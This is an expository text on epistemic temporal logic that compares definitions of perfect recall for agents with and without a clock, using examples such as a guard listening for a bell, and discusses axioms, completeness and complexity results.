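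These agents remember every exchange they took part in, including those that taught them nothing. If Anne and Bill pool their knowledge twice in a row, both can tell that they did so twice rather than once. The agents also learn which earlier exchanges their partners joined. After Anne takes part in an exchange, every sequence she considers possible consists of a sequence she considered possible before the exchange, then the exchange itself, possibly followed by exchanges without her. This is what the history condition requires. Exchanges without her leave her information set unchanged. Since indistinguishability is an equivalence relation here, the agents have perfect recall in both senses.

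Such agents can remain uncertain about what the others know even when they have no uncertainty left about the world. Balbiani and van Ditmarsch give an example with agents a, b, c and d. Each knows p at first but considers it possible that none of the others knows whether p is true. First a, b and c pool their knowledge, then b, c and d, and then a, b and d. All four now have all the group's information about the world. Yet c does not know that a knows that d knows p, because a learned this in the third exchange, when c was absent. Another exchange among a, b and c resolves this uncertainty but leaves others, and however long the sequence of exchanges, a further one can still be informative. If the agents shared a clock, they would have common knowledge that they were all fully informed as soon as they were.

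In that logic, agents do not notice exchanges among others. Asynchrony can also arise when there is a delay between sending and receiving a message. *Axiomatisation for an asynchronous epistemic logic with sending and receiving messages* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2025) gives the example of a podcast whose episodes appear at irregular intervals. Three friends listen to the episodes in order, each at their own pace. Alice remembers which episodes she has heard and in what order, but she does not know whether Bob heard the first episode before her, after her or not at all.

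Alice's memory is perfect in the sense of the experience condition, but this model does not satisfy S5, because Balbiani and colleagues assume that an agent never considers it possible that there are messages it has not yet received. After hearing one episode, Alice believes it is the only one released, even if a second is already out. Once she hears the second, she considers it possible that it was already available when she listened to the first. No history she previously considered possible leads to this one, so the history condition fails. It fails because she has given up an assumption that may have been false, not because she has forgotten anything she heard.

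## Definitions of recall that build in a clock

Two other definitions of perfect recall step back exactly one event in each history, whereas the history condition allows "zero or more events". Both work for agents that have a clock. An agent without a clock can fail either definition even if it has forgotten nothing, and it can satisfy one of them even if it has forgotten something.

### Synchronous perfect recall

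Under synchronous perfect recall (sPR), every history the agent considers possible after an event extends one it considered possible before, by exactly one event:

If he ~ h', then h' = h''f for some history h'' and event f with h ~ h''.

Van Benthem (2001), in *Games in Dynamic-Epistemic Logic*, arrives at this condition from a game theory textbook definition by Osborne and Rubinstein, under which players remember their own moves and the uncertainties they had at each stage. Suppose a move takes the game from position x to position y, and the player cannot tell y from z. Van Benthem's condition is that a single move also led to z, from some position u that the player could not tell from x. If the move from x was her own, the move from u must be the same one. He explicitly assumes a clock, since his proof relies on players knowing how many moves there have been. Witzel also cites a 2003 paper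 by van der Meyden and Wong, on knowledge and branching time, as a source for sPR.

Under S5, sPR guarantees synchronicity. Suppose that an agent could not tell a history of three events from one of five. Applying sPR to the last event of the shorter history shows that, one event earlier, the agent could not tell a history of two events from one of four. After two more steps, the agent cannot tell the empty history from a history k of two events. Because the relation ~ is symmetric, k ~ empty. Applying sPR to the last event of k then requires the empty history to extend some other history by one event, which is impossible. The argument works for any two histories of different lengths, because the shorter one always reaches the empty history first.

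sPR also implies the history condition, since "exactly one event" is a special case of "zero or more events". Conversely, take an agent that satisfies the history condition and has a clock, and suppose that he ~ h'. The history condition provides a prefix h'' of h' with h ~ h''. Because of the clock, h'' is as long as h, and h' is as long as he. So h'' is one event shorter than h', as sPR requires. Under S5, sPR is therefore exactly perfect recall plus synchronicity.

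Van Benthem also turns his condition into a procedure, which takes any game tree and deletes each link between two indistinguishable positions unless the player already could not distinguish the positions one move before them. According to him, this leaves only the uncertainties that players with perfect memory will encounter.

Applying the procedure to the guard without a watch, whose information sets are {empty, t, tt} and {b, tb, bt}, removes all his uncertainty. It first removes the links from the empty history to t and tt, because nothing precedes the empty history. Without the link between the empty history and t, it must also remove the links between t and tt and between b and tb. The link between b and bt would need one between the empty history and b, and the link between tb and bt would need one between t and b, but the guard could always distinguish these. He ends up with six information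 sets of one history each, just like the guard with a watch, good hearing and a perfect memory. Since he had forgotten nothing, the procedure gave him the information a watch would provide and didn't restore any memories.

### The weak version

Weak synchronous perfect recall (wsPR) compares only histories that both have a last event:

If he ~ h'e', then h ~ h'.

Van Benthem and colleagues call this condition "Perfect Recall" and list synchronicity as a separate property. They mention sPR as an alternative, but prefer wsPR because they consider it closer to the literature on games and on the verification of multi-agent systems. However, in *The synchronicity of dynamic epistemic logic*, Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel (2011) observe that distributed-systems theory usually formulates perfect recall as the history condition or a slight variant of it.

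Van Benthem and colleagues also remark that sPR is equivalent to wsPR plus synchronicity. This is correct under S5, but they leave the relation ~ unrestricted, and the equivalence requires ~ to be symmetric. Suppose an agent thinks at the start that an hour may already have passed, and after an hour is certain that it has. The agent satisfies sPR, because the only history it considers possible after the hour extends the empty history by one event. But it is not synchronous, because at the start it considers histories of two different lengths possible.

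Unlike sPR, wsPR does not imply synchronicity, even under S5. The blind agent cannot distinguish any two histories, so it cannot distinguish their predecessors either. It therefore satisfies wsPR without having a clock.

Yet the guard without a watch fails wsPR and so counts as forgetful. He cannot tell b from bt, but removing the last event from each leaves the empty history and b, which he can tell apart because he has heard the bell in b. Witzel concludes that wsPR presupposes synchronicity, because it misclassifies agents that have no clock, but does not imply it.

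The guard still fails when wsPR is applied only to histories of equal length. The histories tb and bt both last two hours, and he cannot tell them apart, but an hour earlier he could tell t from b. Witzel's own example of an agent that has perfect recall but fails wsPR has the same structure. Dégremont and colleagues prove that the equal-length version follows from perfect recall under an additional assumption, which they call synchronous grounding. It requires that if an agent confuses a history with a longer one, it also confuses the shorter history with the initial segment of the longer one that has the same length. The guard violates this assumption because he confuses b with tb but not with t.

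Under wsPR, once an agent notices one event, it has to notice every later event. Suppose that an agent does not notice the event e at h, so that h ~ he, and let g be the history one event before h. By wsPR, g ~ h, so under S5 the agent did not notice the previous event either. Repeating the argument shows that it has noticed nothing since the beginning. The guard may therefore miss silent hours before the bell rings but not afterwards, although missing an hour after the bell has no more to do with forgetting than missing one before it.

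As a result, whether an agent passes can depend on how long the model runs. The guard who remembers his hourly observations with consecutive repetitions removed has the information sets {empty, t, tt}, {b, tb} and {bt} on a two-hour shift, and he satisfies wsPR. On a three-hour shift his memory works the same way, but he fails because he cannot tell bt from btt, although he could tell b from bt.

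### A forgetful agent that passes

Conversely, an agent can satisfy wsPR without having perfect recall. The agent watching the lamp has the information sets {empty, e1e2} and {e1}, so after the lamp has gone off, the agent no longer knows that it was ever on. The agent still satisfies wsPR because the only two different histories it confuses are the empty history and e1e2, and the empty history has no last event.

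This contradicts a proposition in Witzel's 2010 preprint, according to which wsPR implies perfect recall on every S5 model with a single tree. Witzel calls this part of the proposition straightforward and does not spell out a proof. The lamp is such a model, with three histories in a single tree and an equivalence relation between them, so the proposition is false. *Characterizing perfect recall using next-step temporal operators in S5 Epistemic Temporal Logic* (Witzel, 2012) is a journal version of the work.

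The preprint also gives an equivalent form of wsPR that makes the gap easier to see. After an event, each history the agent considers possible must either be the empty history or extend a previously possible history by one event. Witzel finds the exception for the empty history hard to justify, and this exception allows the forgetful agent to satisfy wsPR.

He does recognise the problem for forests. In his example, the agent knows at first that it is in the left of two trees, but an event makes it lose this information. wsPR does not rule out this loss, because the agent confuses its new situation with the root of the other tree, and a root has no last event. The lamp example shows that the problem also arises in a single tree, where an agent can confuse its situation with the root of its own tree. Dégremont and colleagues correctly state that neither wsPR nor perfect recall implies the other.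 They rely on the example with two trees, but the examples of the lamp and the guard without a watch show the same for single trees.

The proposition holds if we add a clause requiring that whenever the history he is indistinguishable from the empty history, h is too. An agent that has left its initial information set can then never return to it. Suppose that he ~ h'. If h' has a last event, wsPR ensures that h is indistinguishable from h' without that event. If h' is empty, the added clause ensures that h is indistinguishable from h'. Either way, h is indistinguishable from some prefix of h', as the history condition requires. On a single tree under S5, a return to the initial information set is therefore the only kind of forgetting that wsPR does not rule out.

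### Comparing the definitions

To judge whether a definition classifies an agent correctly, we need a test for forgetting that does not refer to information sets one event earlier. An agent with perfect recall never stops knowing something that is true and will remain true. The converse also holds if we count every set of histories as a possible object of knowledge, whether or not a formula describes it. Suppose that the history condition fails at a step from h to he, so that at he the agent considers possible some history h' that does not extend any history in [h]. The statement "the current history extends one of those in [h]" stays true once it is true, and the agent knew it at h. At he the agent no longer knows it, because it is false at h'. In the lamp example, with h = e1, the statement is that the lamp has been on.

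An agent therefore fails the history condition exactly when it loses knowledge of a lasting truth. The table compares the results of this test with the three definitions for several agents.

| Agent | Clock? | Loses knowledge of a lasting truth? | History condition | sPR | wsPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with a watch, good hearing and a perfect memory | yes | no | passes | passes | passes |
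| Deaf guard with a watch | yes | no | passes | passes | passes |
| Guard without a watch who remembers whether the bell has rung | no | no | passes | fails (wrongly) | fails (wrongly) |
| Blind agent | no | no | passes | fails (wrongly) | passes |
| Guard with a watch who forgets when the bell rang | yes | yes | fails | fails | fails |
| Guard who knows only whether the bell rang in the last hour | no | yes | fails | fails | fails |
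| Agent watching the lamp | no | yes | fails | fails | passes (wrongly) |

sPR is correct in every row if we read it as a definition of perfect recall together with a clock. It makes errors only if we read it as a definition of perfect recall alone. No similar reading makes wsPR correct in every row. One agent that has no clock and has forgotten nothing satisfies wsPR, but another such agent does not, and an agent that has forgotten something also satisfies it. Dégremont and colleagues regard wsPR as a technical condition whose only intuitive motivation comes from perfect recall when synchronicity is given.

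### Why keep the definitions separate?

The argument for separate definitions assumes that a definition of perfect recall should reject an agent only for lacking memory, and the guard in the third row lacks only a watch.

If all the agents under study have a clock, sPR never wrongly rejects any of them. Van Benthem's use of it is therefore defensible, because his players know the number of moves. But a general theory of memory must also cover agents without a clock. Distributed-systems theorists were already studying such agents when the logicians adopted sPR. Van der Meyden defined perfect recall in 1994 for systems that are "possibly asynchronous".

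A modeller who wants a clock can assume synchronicity separately from perfect recall, since its definition refers to the lengths of histories and not to memory. Under S5, sPR is equivalent to perfect recall plus synchronicity, so assuming both properties gives exactly the same models as assuming sPR.

Conversely, perfect recall cannot be recovered from sPR, wsPR and synchronicity alone. The guard who remembers whether the bell has rung and the guard who knows only about the last hour both lack a watch and fail all three conditions, but only the second has forgotten anything. No combination of the conditions can separate the two guards, so a theory that starts from these conditions cannot express the difference between their memories.

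On synchronous S5 models, where there is a clock, the experience condition, the history condition, sPR and wsPR are equivalent. wsPR is equivalent to the others because two indistinguishable histories always have the same length, so if one has a last event, the other does too, and the exception for the empty history never applies. Using wsPR therefore does no harm to the theorem of van Benthem and colleagues on dynamic epistemic logic, which lists synchronicity among its conditions.

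sPR is also simpler. To check it, we compare each history with the one exactly one event earlier, whereas the history condition may require a search through all the prefixes of h', and the axiom for sPR is correspondingly short. Halpern writes that synchrony and perfect recall together have "particularly pleasant properties". One is that the agent's information becomes steadily finer: once it has told two runs apart, it never confuses them again. The guard without a watch has no such guarantee, since he can tell t from b after one hour but cannot tell tb from bt after two. A proof that relies on this guarantee needs the clock as well as the memory, and with separate definitions it has to state both assumptions.

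## Axioms for recall with and without a clock

In a formal proof, assumptions about memory and time take the form of axioms. An axiom must be valid, meaning true everywhere in every model that satisfies the assumptions. A set of axioms is complete if it is enough to prove every valid formula. The S5 principles cover knowledge and a standard set of axioms covers time, but neither relates the two. Perfect recall ties what an agent knows now to what it knew before, so it needs its own axiom, and the right one depends on whether the agent has a clock.

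### The axiom for agents with a clock

Let ○φ mean that φ is true at the next moment of a run. For agents with perfect recall and a clock, Halpern and colleagues use an axiom they call KT2:

K○φ → ○Kφ

If an agent knows that φ will hold next, then at the next moment it will know that φ holds. This is valid because the agent has a clock and remembers everything, so any history it considers possible at the next moment is one it considers possible now with exactly one event added. The agent knows now that φ will be true one event later, so φ is true at each of these longer histories.

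In ETL, let ◇φ mean that some event can happen next after which φ is true. The counterpart of KT2 is then:

◇Lp → L◇p

In terms of possibility instead of knowledge, KT2 is the principle that if some event would lead the agent to consider p possible, the agent must already consider it possible that some event leads to p. An S5 model makes KT2 true at every history, whatever p stands for, if and only if the model satisfies synchronous perfect recall (sPR).

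The formula fails for the guard without a watch. Let p be true only at the empty history, and suppose that the first hour of the shift is silent. At t the guard still considers the empty history possible, so Lp is true at t and ◇Lp is true at the empty history. But no event leads to the empty history, so ◇p is false everywhere, and so is L◇p. In terms of knowledge, he knows at the start that at least an hour will have passed after the next event, but after that event he does not know that an hour has passed, because he did not notice that the next moment had arrived.

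A clock without perfect recall is not enough either. Consider the guard who has a watch but forgets when the bell rang, and suppose p is true only at bt. At t, ◇Lp is true because he will consider bt possible if the bell rings next. But L◇p is false because at t he still knows that the first hour was silent, which rules out bt.

### Why knowledge of lasting truths is not enough

Without a clock, a natural replacement for KT2 is an axiom that does not mention the next moment. Let Gφ mean that φ is true now and at all later moments of the run. KT1, which Ladner and Reif first discussed, is:

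KGφ → GKφ

KT1 is the principle that an agent with perfect recall never stops knowing something that is true and will remain true. An early draft of the textbook by Fagin and colleagues conjectured that KT1 and the standard axioms were complete for perfect recall. Van der Meyden showed in 1994 that they are not.

This may seem surprising, since an agent fails the history condition exactly when it loses knowledge of a lasting truth. But that test counted every set of histories as a possible object of knowledge. An axiom covers only what a formula can express. Suppose that a lamp has three possible runs, and that an agent sees only its present colour:

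| Run | Colours | Hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | white, green, green, … | never |
| 2 | white, red, green, green, … | from the moment the lamp turns green |
| 3 | white, red, green, green, … | never |

Once the lamp is green, the agent no longer knows whether the lamp was ever red, so it does not have perfect recall. A fault occurs only after red, so an agent that remembered the colours could rule out a fault in run 1, but this agent cannot.

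Yet every instance of KT1 is true in this model. The agent forgets a lasting truth, that the lamp has been red, but no formula about colours, faults, knowledge and the future expresses this. When the lamp turns from red to green, the agent starts to consider run 1 possible. But the green stages of run 1 differ from those of run 3 only in their past, so the same formulas are true at both, and the agent already considered run 3 possible while the lamp was red. It therefore loses no lasting knowledge that a formula can express. Everything provable from KT1 and the standard axioms is true in this model, so those axioms cannot prove any formula that is valid for perfect recall but false here.

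### Adding the order of the agent's states

Van der Meyden's stronger axiom, KT3, is such a formula. It uses the operator "until", where φ U ψ means that ψ is true now or at some later moment, and that φ is true at every moment before then.

Kφ₁ ∧ ○(Kφ₂ ∧ ¬Kφ₃) → L(Kφ₁ U [Kφ₂ U ¬φ₃])

The part before the arrow describes a single step. The agent knows φ₁ now, and at the next moment it knows φ₂ but does not know φ₃, so it considers it possible that φ₃ is false. According to the part after the arrow, the agent must already consider possible a point from which there is first a period in which it knows φ₁, then a period in which it knows φ₂, and then a moment at which φ₃ is false. Either period may be empty.

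The formulas φ₁ and φ₂ describe the agent's state before and after the step. KT3 requires that, in the possibility the agent now considers, it would have passed through the same states in the same order. "Until" does not specify how long each state lasts, a requirement for an agent without a clock.

At the start of run 1, let φ₁ be "the lamp is white", φ₂ "the lamp is green" and φ₃ "there is no fault". The part before the arrow is true because the agent sees white and then green, and when it sees green it cannot rule out a fault. The part after the arrow requires a run that goes from white to green to a fault with no other colour in between. The only run with a fault passes through red, so KT3 is false.

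The guard without a watch satisfies KT3. Suppose the bell rings in the first hour, and let φ₁ be "the bell has not rung", φ₂ "the bell has rung" and φ₃ "fewer than two hours have passed". After the ring he does not know φ₃, because he considers both tb and bt possible. Both histories have a period before the ring followed by a period after it, and two hours have passed by the end. The first period is longer in tb and the second is longer in bt, but KT3 does not depend on their lengths.

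Halpern and colleagues prove that KT3 is valid by using form (c) of perfect recall, which steps back one event at a time. If the agent does not know φ₃ at the next moment, then φ₃ is false at some point that the agent cannot distinguish from that moment. Form (c) then gives two cases. In the first, the agent also cannot distinguish this point from the present, and both periods are empty. In the second, the agent cannot distinguish some earlier point in the same run from the present, so it knows φ₁ there. It cannot distinguish any of the later points, up to the one where φ₃ is false, from the next moment, so it knows φ₂ throughout them.

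If φ₁ and φ₂ are trivially true, KT3 reduces to KGφ₃ → ○Kφ₃. Since a lasting truth is still a lasting truth at the next moment, applying this step repeatedly gives KT1. KT3 therefore adds to KT1 the information about the agent's states along the way.

Together with the standard axioms, KT3 is complete for agents with perfect recall, and KT2 is complete for agents with perfect recall and a clock. Both results hold for any number of agents, whether or not all runs begin in the same state. To prove completeness, Halpern and colleagues take any formula that the axioms do not refute and build a system in which it is true at some point. Each agent's local state is a list of the information it has had so far. They omit consecutive repetitions from the list for KT3 but keep them for KT2, so that the agent can tell the time from the list's length.

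The same contrast appears for no learning, the mirror image of perfect recall. With a clock, the axiom is the converse of KT2, ○Kφ → K○φ, but without one it again needs "until". In his lecture slides, van der Meyden also keeps KT2 and KT3 unchanged for branching time, where a formula can refer to all possible continuations of the present. One of the axioms he adds states that if an agent knows something now, it knows it on every continuation.

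### A condition on single steps

KT3 is not available in ETL, which has operators for single events but no "until". Witzel therefore looked for a version of the history condition that refers only to single steps. Under his local condition, if he ~ h', then at least one of the following is true:

(i) h ~ h'.

(ii) h' extends by one event some history h'' with h ~ h''.

(iii) h' extends by one event some history h'' with he ~ h''.

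In case (i), the agent already considered h' possible before e, so it may have missed e. In case (ii), it thinks that one event has occurred, though it may not know which one. In case (iii), it may think that several events have occurred when only one has.

The guard without a watch needs all three cases. If the first hour is silent, he considers the empty history possible at t. Only case (i) permits this, because the empty history does not extend any other history.

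Suppose instead that the bell rings in the first hour. The guard is then at b and considers b, tb and bt possible. Case (ii) covers b, which extends the empty history by one event. It also covers tb, which extends t by one event, because before the ring he considered t, a silent hour, possible.

The first two cases don't cover bt, because before the ring he ruled out both bt and b, the history that bt extends. Case (iii) covers it, because he now considers b possible and one more silent hour, which he would not notice, leads from b to bt. On a longer shift, applying case (iii) again would take him from bt to btt.

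If an agent has a clock, indistinguishable histories have equal length. So h' is one event longer than h, which excludes case (i), and the same length as the history he, which excludes case (iii). Only case (ii) remains, and the local condition becomes sPR.

Under S5, the local condition is equivalent to perfect recall. To show that the local condition implies perfect recall, we note that cases (i) and (ii) give a prefix of h' that the agent considered possible before e, as the history condition requires. In case (iii), we replace h' by the shorter history h'' and start again. Because histories are finite, this process ends in case (i) or (ii). For the converse, we use form (c) again. If h does not match h' itself, it matches an earlier stage, and all later stages up to h' match he. The stage just before h' is either the match for h, which gives case (ii), or a later stage, which gives case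 (iii).

### From the condition to a formula

The three cases translate directly into a formula, one for each event e:

⟨e⟩Lp → Lp ∨ L◇p ∨ ⟨e⟩L◇p

If e can happen and the agent would then consider p possible, then either the agent considers p possible now, or it considers it possible now that p will hold after one event, or after e it will consider it possible that p holds one event later. The guard is no longer a counterexample when p is true only at the empty history, because he considers p possible at the start of his shift, so Lp is true.

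This formula defines the local condition. Suppose that the condition holds and that ⟨e⟩Lp is true at h. Then p is true at some h' with he ~ h'. One of the three cases applies to h', so the corresponding part of the right-hand side is true at h. For the converse, suppose that the formula is true at every history, whatever p stands for. Given he ~ h', let p be true only at h'. Then ⟨e⟩Lp is true at h, so one of the three parts on the right is also true at h. Since p is true only at h', h' must fall under the corresponding case.

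Witzel obtains this result from Sahlqvist's theorem. For modal formulas of a certain syntactic form, the theorem gives a way to calculate the condition they express and guarantees that they are complete as axioms for the structures that satisfy this condition. Witzel concludes that his formula and S5 together are complete for perfect recall in ETL.

The second conclusion does not follow, because Sahlqvist's theorem concerns all structures that satisfy the condition, including some that are not trees. In such a structure a state can be its own successor. The following formula is valid for perfect recall on trees, but the axioms do not prove it:

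⟨e⟩(Lp ∧ K(◇p → p)) → Lp ∨ L◇p

Suppose that after e the agent considers p possible and knows that p can hold after the next event only if it holds already. If neither part of the right-hand side were true, every history where p holds that the agent considers possible after e would fall under case (iii). It would extend a shorter history that the agent also considers possible, and p would have to hold in that shorter history too. We could then step back forever, which is impossible in a tree.

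If a structure contains a loop, we can step back through it forever. For example, suppose a structure has three states, x, y and z, where event e leads from x to y and another event leads from z back to z. The agent cannot tell y from z, and p is true only at z. This structure satisfies S5 and the local condition, but the formula is false at x. Witzel's formula therefore identifies the models with perfect recall, but it is not enough to prove everything that is valid in them. KT1 has the same limitation. The complete system with KT3 includes a rule of induction over the moments of a run, which the next-step system lacks.

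### When a clock changes the logic

Halpern and colleagues show that if we assume nothing about memory, the same formulas about knowledge and the future are valid with and without a clock (synchrony). The standard axioms are complete in both cases, without any axiom connecting knowledge and time.

This is because these formulas cannot refer to the past. Take any system in which the agents have no clock. For every point and every time n, we copy the point's run so that the copy reaches the point at time n, either by cutting off part of the run's beginning or by adding dummy moments in front. We then add the time to each agent's local state, which gives every agent a clock. At any time n, an agent still considers possible a copy of every point it considered possible in the original system, so the same formulas about knowledge and the future remain true.

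This construction does not work for agents with perfect recall because it changes how runs begin, and an agent that remembers its past states could use the difference to tell the copies apart. With perfect recall, a clock does add valid formulas, including KT2.

A clock makes no such difference to the difficulty of deciding whether a formula is valid. The main results for the language with "next" and "until" are:

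| Assumption about memory | One agent | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| None, with or without a clock | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Perfect recall, with or without a clock | double-exponential time | nonelementary time |

PSPACE problems are those that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the input. For perfect recall, the time bound is a tower of exponentials whose height is one more than the formula's alternation depth. This depth counts how often the agent changes as we move inwards through nested knowledge operators, starting from one. For example, "Anne knows that Bill does not know that Anne knows p" has depth 3. With one agent, the depth is at most 1, which gives two exponentials. With more agents, the depth has no limit, so no tower of fixed height is enough, which is what "nonelementary" means.

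The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe a similar explosion for programs that monitor what an agent with synchronous perfect recall knows while a system is running. Such a program tracks the set of states the agent considers possible. Nested knowledge requires sets of such sets, and so on, and each level adds a further exponential increase. The notes also cite Cohen and Lomuscio, who obtain much better bounds for restricted kinds of formulas.

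A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If we add common knowledge to the language, no computable set of axioms is complete for two or more agents with perfect recall, whether or not they have a clock. If we don't assume perfect recall, a complete computable set exists, and exponential time is enough to decide validity.

Belardinelli and Lomuscio (2012), in *Interactions between Knowledge and Time in a First-Order Logic for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a language with quantifiers over individuals. They find that giving agents a clock (synchrony) still adds no valid formulas on its own, but does add some when the agents also have perfect recall. They also extend the completeness results to formulas in which each operator for knowledge or time applies to a statement with at most one free variable.

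### Languages that can refer to the past

With an operator for the previous moment, formulas can express the time. "There is no previous moment" is true only at time 0, "the previous moment had no previous moment" only at time 1, and so on. For agents with a clock, every formula of the form "if the time is m, the agent knows that the time is m" is valid, even without any assumption about memory. For the guard without a watch, the formula for m = 1 is false at t, because the time is 1 and he does not know it.

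Knowing the time also has less direct consequences. In *Axioms for Logics of Knowledge and Past Time*, French, van der Meyden and Reynolds (2005) consider two statements, x and y, that may each have been true at even times and false at odd times so far. If an agent with a clock considers it possible that x has followed this pattern and is true now, the present time must be even. The agent therefore knows that if y has followed the pattern too, y is true now.

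French and colleagues introduce a rule to capture such inferences. If α → β is provable and α and β have no atomic statements in common, we may infer α → Kβ. Without shared atomic statements, α can imply β only through what it implies about the time, and an agent with a clock knows the time. A second rule allows a proof to introduce new atomic statements that behave like a simple clock. Their system is complete for synchrony, but they consider it complicated and would like a simpler one.

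References to the past make the axiom for perfect recall simpler. Let φ S ψ ("φ since ψ") mean that ψ is true now or was true at some earlier moment, and that φ has been true at every moment after that. Halpern and colleagues give the axiom:

(Kφ S Kψ) → K(Kφ S Kψ)

If the agent has known φ ever since it knew ψ, then it knows that this is so. After the bell rings, the guard without a watch has known that it has rung ever since he last knew that it had not. This is true at b, tb and bt, so he knows it, although he does not know how long ago the change happened. The agent that sees only the present colour of the lamp violates the axiom. After the lamp turns green in run 2, the agent does not know that it once knew the lamp was red, although it did, because it cannot rule out run 1, in which the lamp was never red.

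## Remembering when beliefs may be false

Under S5, an agent is never wrong, and the experience, history and local conditions are equivalent. But a person who received false information can still remember all of it. Witzel therefore drops S5 and asks what perfect recall means for an agent whose information may be false.

The usual logic for an agent whose beliefs may be false is KD45, which *True Lies* (2016) uses for agents with consistent beliefs. KD45 keeps S5's two introspection principles, which concern what the agent knows about its own knowledge. It replaces the principle that whatever the agent knows is true with the weaker principle that the agent never believes a contradiction. We now read Kφ as "the agent is certain that φ".

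When beliefs may be false, [h], the set of histories the agent considers possible at h, need no longer contain h. It must contain at least one history, because an agent that considers nothing possible is certain of everything, including contradictions. The relation ~ need no longer be symmetric, since an agent may consider h' possible at h but rule out h at h'.

### A guard who is certain of the wrong time

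Suppose a guard without a watch assumes that nothing happens unless he notices it. Until he hears the bell, he is certain that his shift has just begun. Once he hears it, he is certain that it rang in the first hour and that no time has passed since. So [empty], [t] and [tt] all equal {empty}, and [b], [tb] and [bt] all equal {b}.

This guard's beliefs satisfy KD45. He is right about the time at the empty history and at b, and wrong everywhere else. For example, after two silent hours he is certain that no time has passed.

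His memory is nevertheless as good as that of the guard who knows that he may have missed some hours. However many silent hours have passed, his collapsed experience is {empty} before the bell and {empty} {b} after it, so the experience condition holds. The history condition holds because b extends the empty history, and the local condition holds because b extends it by exactly one event. A silent hour does not change his beliefs, which case (i) of the local condition allows.

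Under S5, an agent that is always certain of the time is synchronous. This guard is always certain of the time but is not synchronous, because at t he considers the empty history possible, and its length differs from that of t.

### Why the experience condition requires introspection

If h ~ h', the experience condition requires the same collapsed experience at h and h'. The experiences therefore end with the same information set, so [h] = [h'].

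Both introspection principles follow. If the agent is certain of φ at h, then φ is true throughout [h]. The agent has the same information set at every h' it considers possible, so it is certain of φ there too. The same reasoning applies if it is not certain of φ. An agent that can compare whole experiences can also compare its present state with the state it would be in elsewhere.

If the agent also has only true beliefs, then at every history h it considers h possible, so h is in [h]. Whenever h ~ h', [h] equals [h'], so h is also in [h'], which means h' ~ h. The relation is then symmetric as well, and the model satisfies S5. So if an agent meets the experience condition but the model does not satisfy S5, the agent must have a false belief at some history.

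The experience condition also appears in game theory that does not assume S5. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) studies games whose players may be unaware of parts of the game, so a player's information set can lie in a different tree from her actual position. Such a game has perfect recall exactly when each player has had the same experience at every position she considers possible.

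### Four ways for the conditions to disagree

Witzel separates the three conditions with four small models. The information sets below are one way of filling them in.

| Model | Information sets | Experience condition | History condition | Local condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | [empty] = {empty}; [e1] = [e2] = {e1}; [e1e3] = [e2e3] = {e2e3} | holds | fails | fails |
| (b) | [empty] = {empty}; [e1] = {e2}; [e2] = {e1} | fails | holds | holds |
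| (c) | [empty] = {empty, e2}; [e1] = {e2e3}; [e2] = {e2}; [e2e3] = {e2e3} | fails | holds | holds |
| (d) | [empty] = {empty}; [e1] = {e2e3}; [e2] = {e2}; [e2e3] = {e2e3} | fails | holds | fails |

In model (a), the agent is certain after the first event that it was e1, whether or not it was. After e3, the agent is certain that the first event was e2. It has the same sequence of information sets in both branches, so its past experience gives it no reason to exclude either, and the experience condition holds. But the agent had ruled out e2 after the first event, and now it considers a history that begins with e2 possible. Witzel interprets this as the agent having forgotten that it could exclude this history.

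In model (b), the agent is certain at e1 that it is at e2, and certain at e2 that it is at e1. At e1 it therefore believes that e2 has happened and also believes that it does not believe this. The experience condition fails because the agent would have a different information set at the history it considers possible. The history condition holds because e1 and e2 both extend the empty history, which the agent considered possible at the start.

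In model (c), the agent initially thinks that e2 may already have happened. After e1, it is certain that it is at e2e3, which extends e2 by one event, so the history and local conditions hold. But on the way to e2e3 it would have passed through the information set {e2}, which it has never been in. If it remembered its past information sets, it could rule out e2e3.

Model (d) differs only in that the agent starts out certain that nothing has happened. After e1 it again believes that it is at e2e3. The history condition still holds, because e2e3 extends the empty history and the condition allows any number of events in between. The local condition fails because it requires the agent to consider e2 possible either before or after e1, and the agent does neither.

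The experience and history conditions are therefore independent. The local condition still implies the history condition, by the same argument as under S5, but model (d) shows that the converse fails. Models (b) and (c) violate introspection, but (a) and (d), filled in as above, satisfy KD45, so the experience and history conditions remain independent even for agents with consistent, introspective beliefs.

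### Memory and changes of mind

Whether the agent in model (a) has forgotten anything depends on what e3 is. Suppose e1 is a ring of the bell, e2 is a silent hour, and e3 is a colleague's remark that the bell did not ring. The remark corrects a false belief if the first hour was silent, but replaces a true belief with a false one if the bell rang. The agent's beliefs change the same way in both cases, and the history condition rules out both.

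The history condition makes false beliefs about the past permanent. Every history the agent considers possible later must extend one it considers possible now. If it is wrongly certain that the bell rang in the first hour, every history it later considers possible also begins with a ring, so no later evidence can change its mind. Under S5 the condition only preserves knowledge of lasting truths, but under KD45 it also preserves belief in lasting falsehoods.

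The experience condition allows the agent to correct false beliefs, but also to abandon a true one for no good reason. Witzel remarks that such changes are not obviously a rational way to revise beliefs, and that modelling them properly requires a full logic of belief.

Dégremont and colleagues describe one approach, which keeps an S5 information set but also orders the histories by plausibility. The agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible histories of its information set. If we describe model (a) this way, the information set after the first event is {e1, e2}, and the agent considers e1 more plausible. After e3, the information set is {e1e3, e2e3}, and the agent considers e2e3 more plausible. The information sets satisfy all three conditions, so the agent has perfect recall and has only changed its mind.

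Witzel shows that a KD45 model satisfies the experience condition if and only if its S5 closure satisfies the local condition. The S5 closure of a relation is the smallest equivalence relation that contains it. In a KD45 model, it groups together exactly those histories at which the agent has the same beliefs. For the guard who is certain of the wrong time, the closure gives the sets {empty, t, tt} and {b, tb, bt}, the same sets as for the guard who merely does not know the time.

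The result can fail if the agent has inconsistent beliefs. Suppose we change model (a) so that the agent considers nothing possible at e1 and e2. The experiences in the two branches still match, but the closure no longer groups e1 with e2 and violates the local condition at e3. Witzel excludes such cases by requiring that an agent whose beliefs become inconsistent never recovers, a condition he calls "persistent insanity".

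### When the local condition is enough

In a single tree, if the agent satisfies both introspection principles, the local condition implies the experience condition. We can prove this by induction on the combined length of two histories.

Suppose that he ~ h'. By introspection, [he] = [h']. In case (i) of the local condition, h ~ h', so e left the information set unchanged and we can compare h with h' instead. In case (ii), the agent at h considered the history one event before h' possible. These two shorter histories give the same experience, and the last event of each adds the same information set. In case (iii), the agent at he also considers the history one event before h' possible, so the last event of h' only adds a repetition.

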